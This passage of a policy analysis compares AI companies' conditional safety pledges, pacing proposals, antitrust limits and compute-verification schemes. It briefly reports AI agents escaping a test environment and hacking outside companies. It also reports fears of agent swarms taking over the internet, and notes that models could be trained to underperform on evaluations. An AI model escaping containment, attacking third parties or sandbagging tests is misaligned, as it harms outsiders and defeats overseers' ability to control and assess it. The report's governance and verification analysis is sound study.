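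| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board may reverse the decision | Safeguards in that area, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise and they remain stricter than the rival's | The change itself, and information to show that its safeguards are still stricter |
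| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 | Not adopt similar protocols; for security, offer a similar model that has caused no severe harm | Nobody named for this decision; internal councils approve response plans | Its adoption of the framework's protocols; its security levels | Nothing about the change; it aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Have a public model of similar capability with weaker safeguards or security | An internal governance body | Safeguards against misuse; security, to the level of similar models | As in version 2.0 |

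The evidence each company needs varies widely. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold, although rivals keep their unfinished models secret. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" what has happened. Its framework covers a rival that develops a dangerous system without releasing it, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, gives release as the trigger. This matters because outsiders can test a released model but can only guess about one still in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's later version relies on public models, so it is the easiest to check. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because one careless release by any developer could loosen the requirements for Google's next model.

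Only OpenAI's clause has a firm minimum. If two companies both adopted it, only the stricter one could relax its safeguards, and only to a point just above the other's, so they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Under Anthropic's clause, a company could drop to its rival's level or below it. Google DeepMind could match its rivals on security. It took rivals' weaker safeguards into account when judging the risks of misuse, but not when judging the risks of using models that speed up AI research.

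Google DeepMind's February 2025 competitor clause was, in principle, the broadest. The company warned that adopting its protocols at all "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones, which made the whole framework conditional. By September it had removed that sentence and kept the milder statement that some safeguards benefit society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. Rivals' conduct became one of several factors in each decision about a model. This probably made relaxation harder to notice, because Google DeepMind would no longer have to declare at a particular moment that it was using a competitor clause.

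### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's own plans are fairly modest. They include keeping at least the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and logging all critical AI development work so that it can search the records for threats. Its recommendations for developers are much more demanding. At the highest threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that not even users or thieves backed by a leading state could cause catastrophic harm with its model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security against theft by states, which version 2.2 had required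 for Anthropic's own most advanced models.

Two kinds of publication partly replace Anthropic's promise to pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are "not hard commitments" but that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the benefits justify it. The procedure is more demanding than the old footnote's if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals already impose similar risks. Anthropic must then use the report to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation, after which the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

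Anthropic would still delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. Anthropic had earlier estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Two years of progress in one would therefore be roughly a thousandfold increase.

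In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It then promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The commitment for the second situation is a true conditional restraint pledge. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a rival merely introduces a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay.

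This leaves out the case that Anthropic itself gives as its reason for the change, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case or when it lacks the evidence to tell, and it concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether either situation applies. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower to weaker ones that it might raise. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed grounds for thinking a rival was careless before it could relax its safeguards. Under the new one, it has to wait only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are far behind. As a result, the policy now favours going ahead when rivals are secretive, whereas before it favoured restraint.

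### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore dropped the promise before it needed to use the footnote.

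In its announcement, Anthropic also described three practical difficulties. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted slowly as their priorities shifted towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

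These difficulties explain the move away from fixed safety levels better than they explain the decision to drop the promise to pause. Such a promise is inconvenient but still makes sense if a company cannot tell whether its model is dangerous and cannot yet build the safeguards a dangerous model would need. The case for dropping it rests almost entirely on the claim that one company pausing alone would do no good.

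Williams and Freund dispute part of that claim. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. In their view, a Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and that it could also have made modest promises that did not depend on other companies, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

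Other critics, they report, felt misled because Anthropic had let people think that the promise to pause was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in a long post explaining it that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He argued that sufficient regulation looked unlikely and that the highest security standards were not yet achievable. Some critics argue that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. On the wording, they have the better case. Version 2.2 contains the plain sentence "we will pause training", and Anthropic introduced it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. The footnote did make the promise conditional, as Williams and Freund point out, but it was on the thirteenth page.

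Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company would break or explain away. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards. This argument is good if the old promise was empty but weaker if it would have delayed Anthropic even for a few months, and nobody outside the company can know whether it would have.

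### One author and one judge

Under all of these policies, the company interprets its own promises and can rewrite them. OpenAI's safety group advises, but the chief executive can decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Anthropic allows more checks on its work than the others do. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party reviews whether the company has followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. An independent reviewer must also examine any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model if the public version omits important information. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who can publish disagreement but cannot stop a release.

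No rival signed any of these documents, so none can demand an explanation when a company relaxes its safeguards. A rival accused of carelessness also has no right to notice or a hearing. By contrast, a naval power that invoked an escalator clause had to tell the other treaty powers why. The Seoul text had many signatories, but each kept its own thresholds.

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, which gives regulators some power over the companies' published plans. But Anthropic covers those duties in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework for them while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its internal foundation. The companies therefore remain largely free to change the promises that go beyond the law. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling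 Policy* four times. Version 3.4 (2026) still listed the appendix on competitors in its contents, a month after Favaro and Clark wrote that the company would expect to slow down if other frontier developers did.

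## Pledges to slow down if others do, May to December 2026

In 2026 people across the AI industry began to talk about slowing down together, and they issued a series of public statements about it from May to the end of November. Very few of these were conditional restraint pledges. Most of the companies' firm promises were modest and did not depend on what their rivals did. Companies expected to join a slowdown of the whole frontier, or left it to governments to arrange one.

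### A walkout and an expectation

The first statement, in May, proposed a walkout by AI researchers that would start only when enough of them had signed. Economists call this an assurance contract. Early signers don't risk holding back alone, the worst outcome in the assurance game, because their promise takes effect only if many others have made it too. But a threshold low enough to reach may be too low to slow a company that can hand the work to its models. Anthropic reported that, by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

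In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The systems for checking this did not exist, and the only outright promise was that the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that published the essay, would do research and "take actions to help build" them. Favaro and Clark wrote in the essay that Anthropic would not go first because, although one laboratory could pause immediately, that would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

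Six days later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to extend President Trump's executive order on AI to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In June, OpenAI asked for a body able to pause development.

### The employees' request

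On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

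The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. They made no promises themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

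The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI added that acceleration might one day "be so high that the world will need to pace" it. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

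Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The statement fits the assurance game at least as well, because its signatories asked for a way to be sure of each other. But the signatories were employees, who don't choose their companies' strategies, and about 96% of the staff at those three companies had not signed.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to agents that break out of a test environment or to human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as the way to get so many people to sign. Mowshowitz is probably right, but the request was so vague that companies gave up nothing by endorsing it.

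The July incident might have triggered a promise OpenAI had already made. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches "Critical" capability, though only OpenAI could decide whether that requirement applied. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the incident might have crossed that line, and that OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company did deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved and close off researchers' access to it.

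### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went beyond wanting the option to slow down and wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. His second was the July incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

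Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and said it did not mean halting training.

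He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was a promise; the other two were requests. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now", he wrote of the first, and he called on governments to make other companies do the same. In June Anthropic had waited for a means of verification to exist, and in September it began to provide one for itself. Starting this way required comparatively little sacrifice, because evaluators inside a company reveal what it is doing without slowing it down.

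Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. They committed to much less by approving it than Kato Tomosaburo did by accepting the American plan in 1921. Hughes had given Kato a list of ships and a ratio, while Amodei's summary of his second step set no figure that a rival could accept.

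### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump had adopted in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed on four layers of control:

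1. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

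These promises don't depend on what rivals do, and they don't limit how fast a company develops AI. Of the five parts of a restraint pledge, the Accord mainly covers how the parties learn the facts, and even there the auditor reports to the company's own board and has no duty to inform the other signatories.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Accord mentions possible future laws but creates no legal requirements. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Straits Times, in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

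### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, explains that companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The government could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

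The speed limit is the most specific proposal. By law, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after training it. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A company that trained such a model every six months could use each one for this research during 92% of the interval under the 14-day wait, and during half to two thirds of it under the proposed law.

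Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It moved more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security work and held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

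Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so the delay used up at least an eighth to a quarter of it. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic kept its smaller-scale research going, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). But each week of delay also matters more than it used to. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as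 fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The delay was unilateral restraint, since Amodei did not make it conditional on what rivals did. Constantin notes that a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in Gemini. Anthropic held back while its rivals were still racing, which suggests that the delay hurt it less than it would in an assurance game. A company about to train a model that others would want to steal has its own reasons to secure the weights first.

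### Is a pause still on offer?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In June his company had called the option of a pause good for the world and expected to take part if others did.

The two positions are compatible on whether a worldwide pause was feasible, because developers still had no reliable way to verify one. They are harder to reconcile on whether a pause would be desirable. Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A verified pause that included China would address only the first argument, so Anthropic might refuse to pause even if others met the conditions it set in June. It could still keep to the June wording by slowing down instead, since the wording allowed either.

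In the same passage Amodei added that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". On paper this goes further than the company's February 2026 policy revision, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it does depend on Anthropic's own belief, which nobody else can check.

### What binds in December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Kind | What it depends on |
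|---|---|---|---|
| May | Researchers would walk out | Conditional promise | Enough signatures |
| 4 June | Anthropic would slow down or pause | Conditional expectation | Means of verification, and other frontier developers doing the same |
| June | A body should be able to pause development (OpenAI) | Request | Somebody creating the body |
| 28 July | Governments should develop tools for pacing (employees) | Request | The US government |
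| 12 September | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Promise | Nothing |
| 12 September | Developers and governments should limit the pace (Amodei) | Request | Government support, rivals and foreign states |
| 29 September | Six companies adopt controls and audits | Promise | Nothing |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining and waits 14 days before using new models for research | Promise, partly experimental | Nothing |
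| 30 November | Congress should impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, with other rules (Amodei) | Request | Congress |

Only the unconditional statements are in force. None is a treaty or a contract that a rival could enforce. They may still have some legal weight, because the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. Anthropic, listed on the stock market since 19 November, could also be sued by shareholders it had misled.

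The embedded evaluators matter most for future pledges. Their job is to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and the processes that produce them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The naval treaties did not provide for inspectors or anything comparable.

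But an evaluator at Anthropic can establish only what Anthropic is doing. The condition in the June essay concerned other developers, so checking it requires evaluators, or something equally good, at all of them. The Accord partly meets this need. Amodei described it as advocating similar steps across the industry, but an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than someone with an employee's access.

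### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest examples. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train a stronger model before a certain date, their customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies would save some of the money they spend on competing. Having a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures.

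Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a new law, because courts generally protect such petitions. A conditional pledge is harder to classify because "we will if you will" resembles an offer that a rival can accept by doing the same. A plaintiff could use the pledge as evidence of an agreement.

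This may be one reason most of the year's larger proposals were requests to governments. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, listed antitrust among the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown.

On 18 September subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, they will have to show more than that several executives praised the same essay. Amodei's essay helps the defence somewhat, because he wrote that coordinated limits would need government involvement first.

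Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The best argument for a waiver is that it would give companies legal certainty. A company that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers will tend to advise against any discussion of pace with competitors. Companies can learn from guidance what government enforcers will tolerate, but customers can still sue. The main argument against a waiver is that one broad enough to cover limits on training could also shelter an agreement to delay products for profit, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Guidance is probably enough for sharing safety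 methods and incident reports, which seldom reduces output, but is unlikely to be enough for an agreed limit on the rate of progress. A law that imposed the limit would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

### Objections to the plan and its author

Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", according to Fortune (2026), meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals under the guise of responsibility. He said the same of the November plan. Anthropic rejects the charge. The charge has some merit for risk assessments and mandatory tests, which cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. It is weaker for the speed limit, because the wait Amodei describes applies to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. It would therefore fall mainly on the leading companies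 and give the others time to catch up.

Others pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market flotation the week before the June essay, and *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, remarked on the timing. Fortune reported suspicions that Anthropic was stirring up excitement before the sale. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which is consistent with those suspicions, though the rise could have had other causes. A commercial motive gives rivals and foreign governments a reason to discount the warnings, though it wouldn't make them false.

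Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Amodei's November outline partly answers the objection to self-policing by giving the government the power to block a model. The objection applies better to the Accord, which leaves enforcement to the companies.

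Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to lead the field so that its safety practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. Mowshowitz thinks this also draws others into a faster race to build superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. It is plausible that the strategy both spreads safety practices and speeds up the race, and nobody has a good way to measure which effect is larger.

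The Council on Foreign Relations raised a more practical objection to the June proposal, describing it as an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Anthropic had largely conceded this. It cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification can work, but added that verification systems had taken decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

### Talks with China

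Amodei's third step depends on China. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his second essay. Each government could use a hotline to report an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. A hotline would not limit anything or show either government how fast the other's companies were training new models.

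Amodei wants to pursue this cooperation while "holding the line on export controls", the American rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that he also supports three related bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. In effect, Amodei is asking China to hold back while the United States tries to limit its supply of compute.

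Hughes also bargained from strength in 1921, but he conceded the freeze on Pacific bases. Amodei's proposal, as he outlines it, includes no similar concession to China.

### The bills in Congress

The US government has already held back some AI models without a new law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. These decisions followed few published rules, so companies could not easily predict when the government would step in.

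In early December, three main proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in Congress, according to the publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would let states keep stricter laws. Amodei also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
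| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways |

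The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's outline because it includes both embedded evaluators and a form of speed limit. On its face, the draft goes further on liability. It covers a model's unintended actions more generally, while Amodei would hold companies responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care.

The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, or by September 2027 at the latest.

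## Measuring AI development and detecting breaches

Any limit on the pace of AI development needs a measurable quantity. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, ahead of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, concludes that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". The number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what the model can do. The institute also thinks that an outsider could not tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it.

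The same commentary warns that Japan's exit from the Washington treaty left the other signatories with navies organised around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The dates weaken this example, since Japan remained subject to the limits until they lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. The commentary's other example fits AI better. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspectors, and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

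Researchers who work on verification don't propose to count parameters. They would count chips, the computation the chips do and the electricity they draw.

### Candidates for a unit

Tonnage worked as a measure for naval treaties because it tracked a ship's fighting power fairly closely. Of the measures available for AI, compute per training run comes closest to doing the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them cap the operations in one training run, but the caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference that naval negotiators never had to resolve over the tonnage of a battleship.

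A developer under such a ceiling would shift work into forms the ceiling doesn't count, as ship designers did with fuel and boiler water. It could use another model to generate training data, or keep training a model it had declared finished. One of the four proposals tries to prevent the latter with a separate ceiling of 10²³ for later training. Developers would also treat the ceiling as a target, as navies did with the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. Smaller runs would escape notice, as the carrier *Ryujo* did until 1930.

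Better methods are a more serious problem. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, as Lamberth and Scharre reported for image recognition, a fixed compute ceiling becomes ten times looser in two and a half years. Naval architects also found ways to save weight, such as lighter hangar paint, but these never made a ship ten times as strong.

Much of the research behind these better methods needs little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took hardware equivalent to fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and some of the most important ones show their value only in large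 runs, so a frontier developer still needs a lot of chips to find out which ideas are good.

AI is also taking over AI development. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. This weakens compute per training run as a measure, because a company could keep every run under the ceiling while thousands of AI systems improved its methods. Those systems also run on chips, which is a reason to track all of a company's compute and how it is used.

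The simplest such measure is the number of chips each party holds. Chips differ as much as cruisers did, but converting them into H100-equivalents is easier than finding the yardstick Hoover sought for comparing cruisers, because all chips do arithmetic. However, a chip count doesn't show how the owner uses the chips. Japan built submarine tenders that a shipyard could turn into carriers. Similarly, a company can switch chips from serving customers to training by changing the software. It can also rent chips from others.

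Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing work in GPU-hours (hours of work by AI chips), sort it into work that improves capabilities and work that does not, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, a company that isn't pacing itself uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, while a company that is pacing itself uses 20%. An outside auditor would check the figures, and each disclosure would describe perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects classed as not improving capabilities.

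The obvious way to cheat is to misclassify work, much as the US Navy reportedly relabelled half of a cruiser class's ammunition storage as emergency reserves. Dean and Larsen admit that work is hard to classify and that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could cut the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that declared 20% might be using 26%, almost a third more than it admitted and a larger proportional excess than that of the overweight cruisers of the 1920s.

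Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, directly measure capability, which is what people worry about. But the developer controls the model being tested. It could train the model to do badly on the relevant questions, or stop just below the threshold and finish training after the test, much as Japan fitted the Mogami class with light guns on turret rings sized for heavier ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with nuclear arms control. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable physical measurement that would reveal whether an AI system is dangerous. The R Street Institute's objection is strongest here.

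Release dates are the easiest to observe but probably the least useful, since a company can use an unreleased model in its own research for months. The naval ban on new capital ships had a similar gap, because it covered laying down ships but not designing them. Japan's naval staff asked for the design that became the *Yamato* more than two years before the limits expired.

The last candidate is the rate of capability gain, which Anthropic uses in its policy to judge whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. An evaluator would have to give a company's internal models the same tests at regular intervals and write new tests whenever the models mastered the old ones. A company could also rush to finish a strong model before the first measurement, then report slow growth from a high starting point. Similarly, Japan kept the *Mutsu* in 1921 largely because it had entered service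 just in time to count.

### Checking what a developer declares

The most detailed plan for checking compute is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based on existing research and eighteen expert interviews. It covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The owners of such chips would first declare what they have and what they do with it. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

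1. The declared work really took place as described.
2. That work obeys the rules.
3. The declared chips did nothing else on a large scale.
4. No large group of chips is missing from the declarations.

A cheat would choose whichever of these four the inspectors check least well, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

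| Layer | What it would do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Let a chip run only approved system software and keep a signed record of its work | On the market in some chips, but probably not secure against a determined state |
| Network taps | Intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measure how hard the chips are working and compare the total with the declarations | Laboratory tests |
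| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Usable now |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Collect information without the other side's help | Usable now |

The first layer relies on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unless its basic software carries an approved digital signature. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties who don't trust each other feed encrypted data into a program that both have examined. An inspector could use it to run a secret test on a company's secret model, and the program would release only a pass or a fail. Nvidia and Google have produced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions.

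The third layer works more like an audit. During training, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trusted, using the declared data and code. If the results matched, the declared training probably took place. Sensor readings would then show whether the developer's computers had done other work. If the power readings implied 1,000 hours of heavy work and the declared runs explained only 700, the developer would have to account for the other 300.

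*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, from November 2026, tested a simpler use of such sensors. A current sensor outside the chip flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, with a median delay of three seconds. The method compares the sensor's reading with a reference recording of permitted work. If someone corrupts the recording, the check can fail without any sign that it has, and a state that supplied its own recordings would have a strong incentive to corrupt them.

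Verification is also easier if fewer activities are allowed. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes proposals under which monitored chips could run only approved, finished models, and inspectors would recompute a sample of the outputs to check that they came from those models. This would suit a complete pause on training. A slowdown requires checking that the training that continues stays below a ceiling, which is harder, and Lui warns against putting all the effort into the easier problem.

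None of the technical layers is ready to support a treaty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals rely on mechanisms, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, that "do not yet exist at governance grade". In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out that an agreement to stop training today would probably mean switching data centres off and sending inspectors to check that they stayed off. With better verification tools, the data centres could be switched back on under the agreement.

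### Chips that nobody declares

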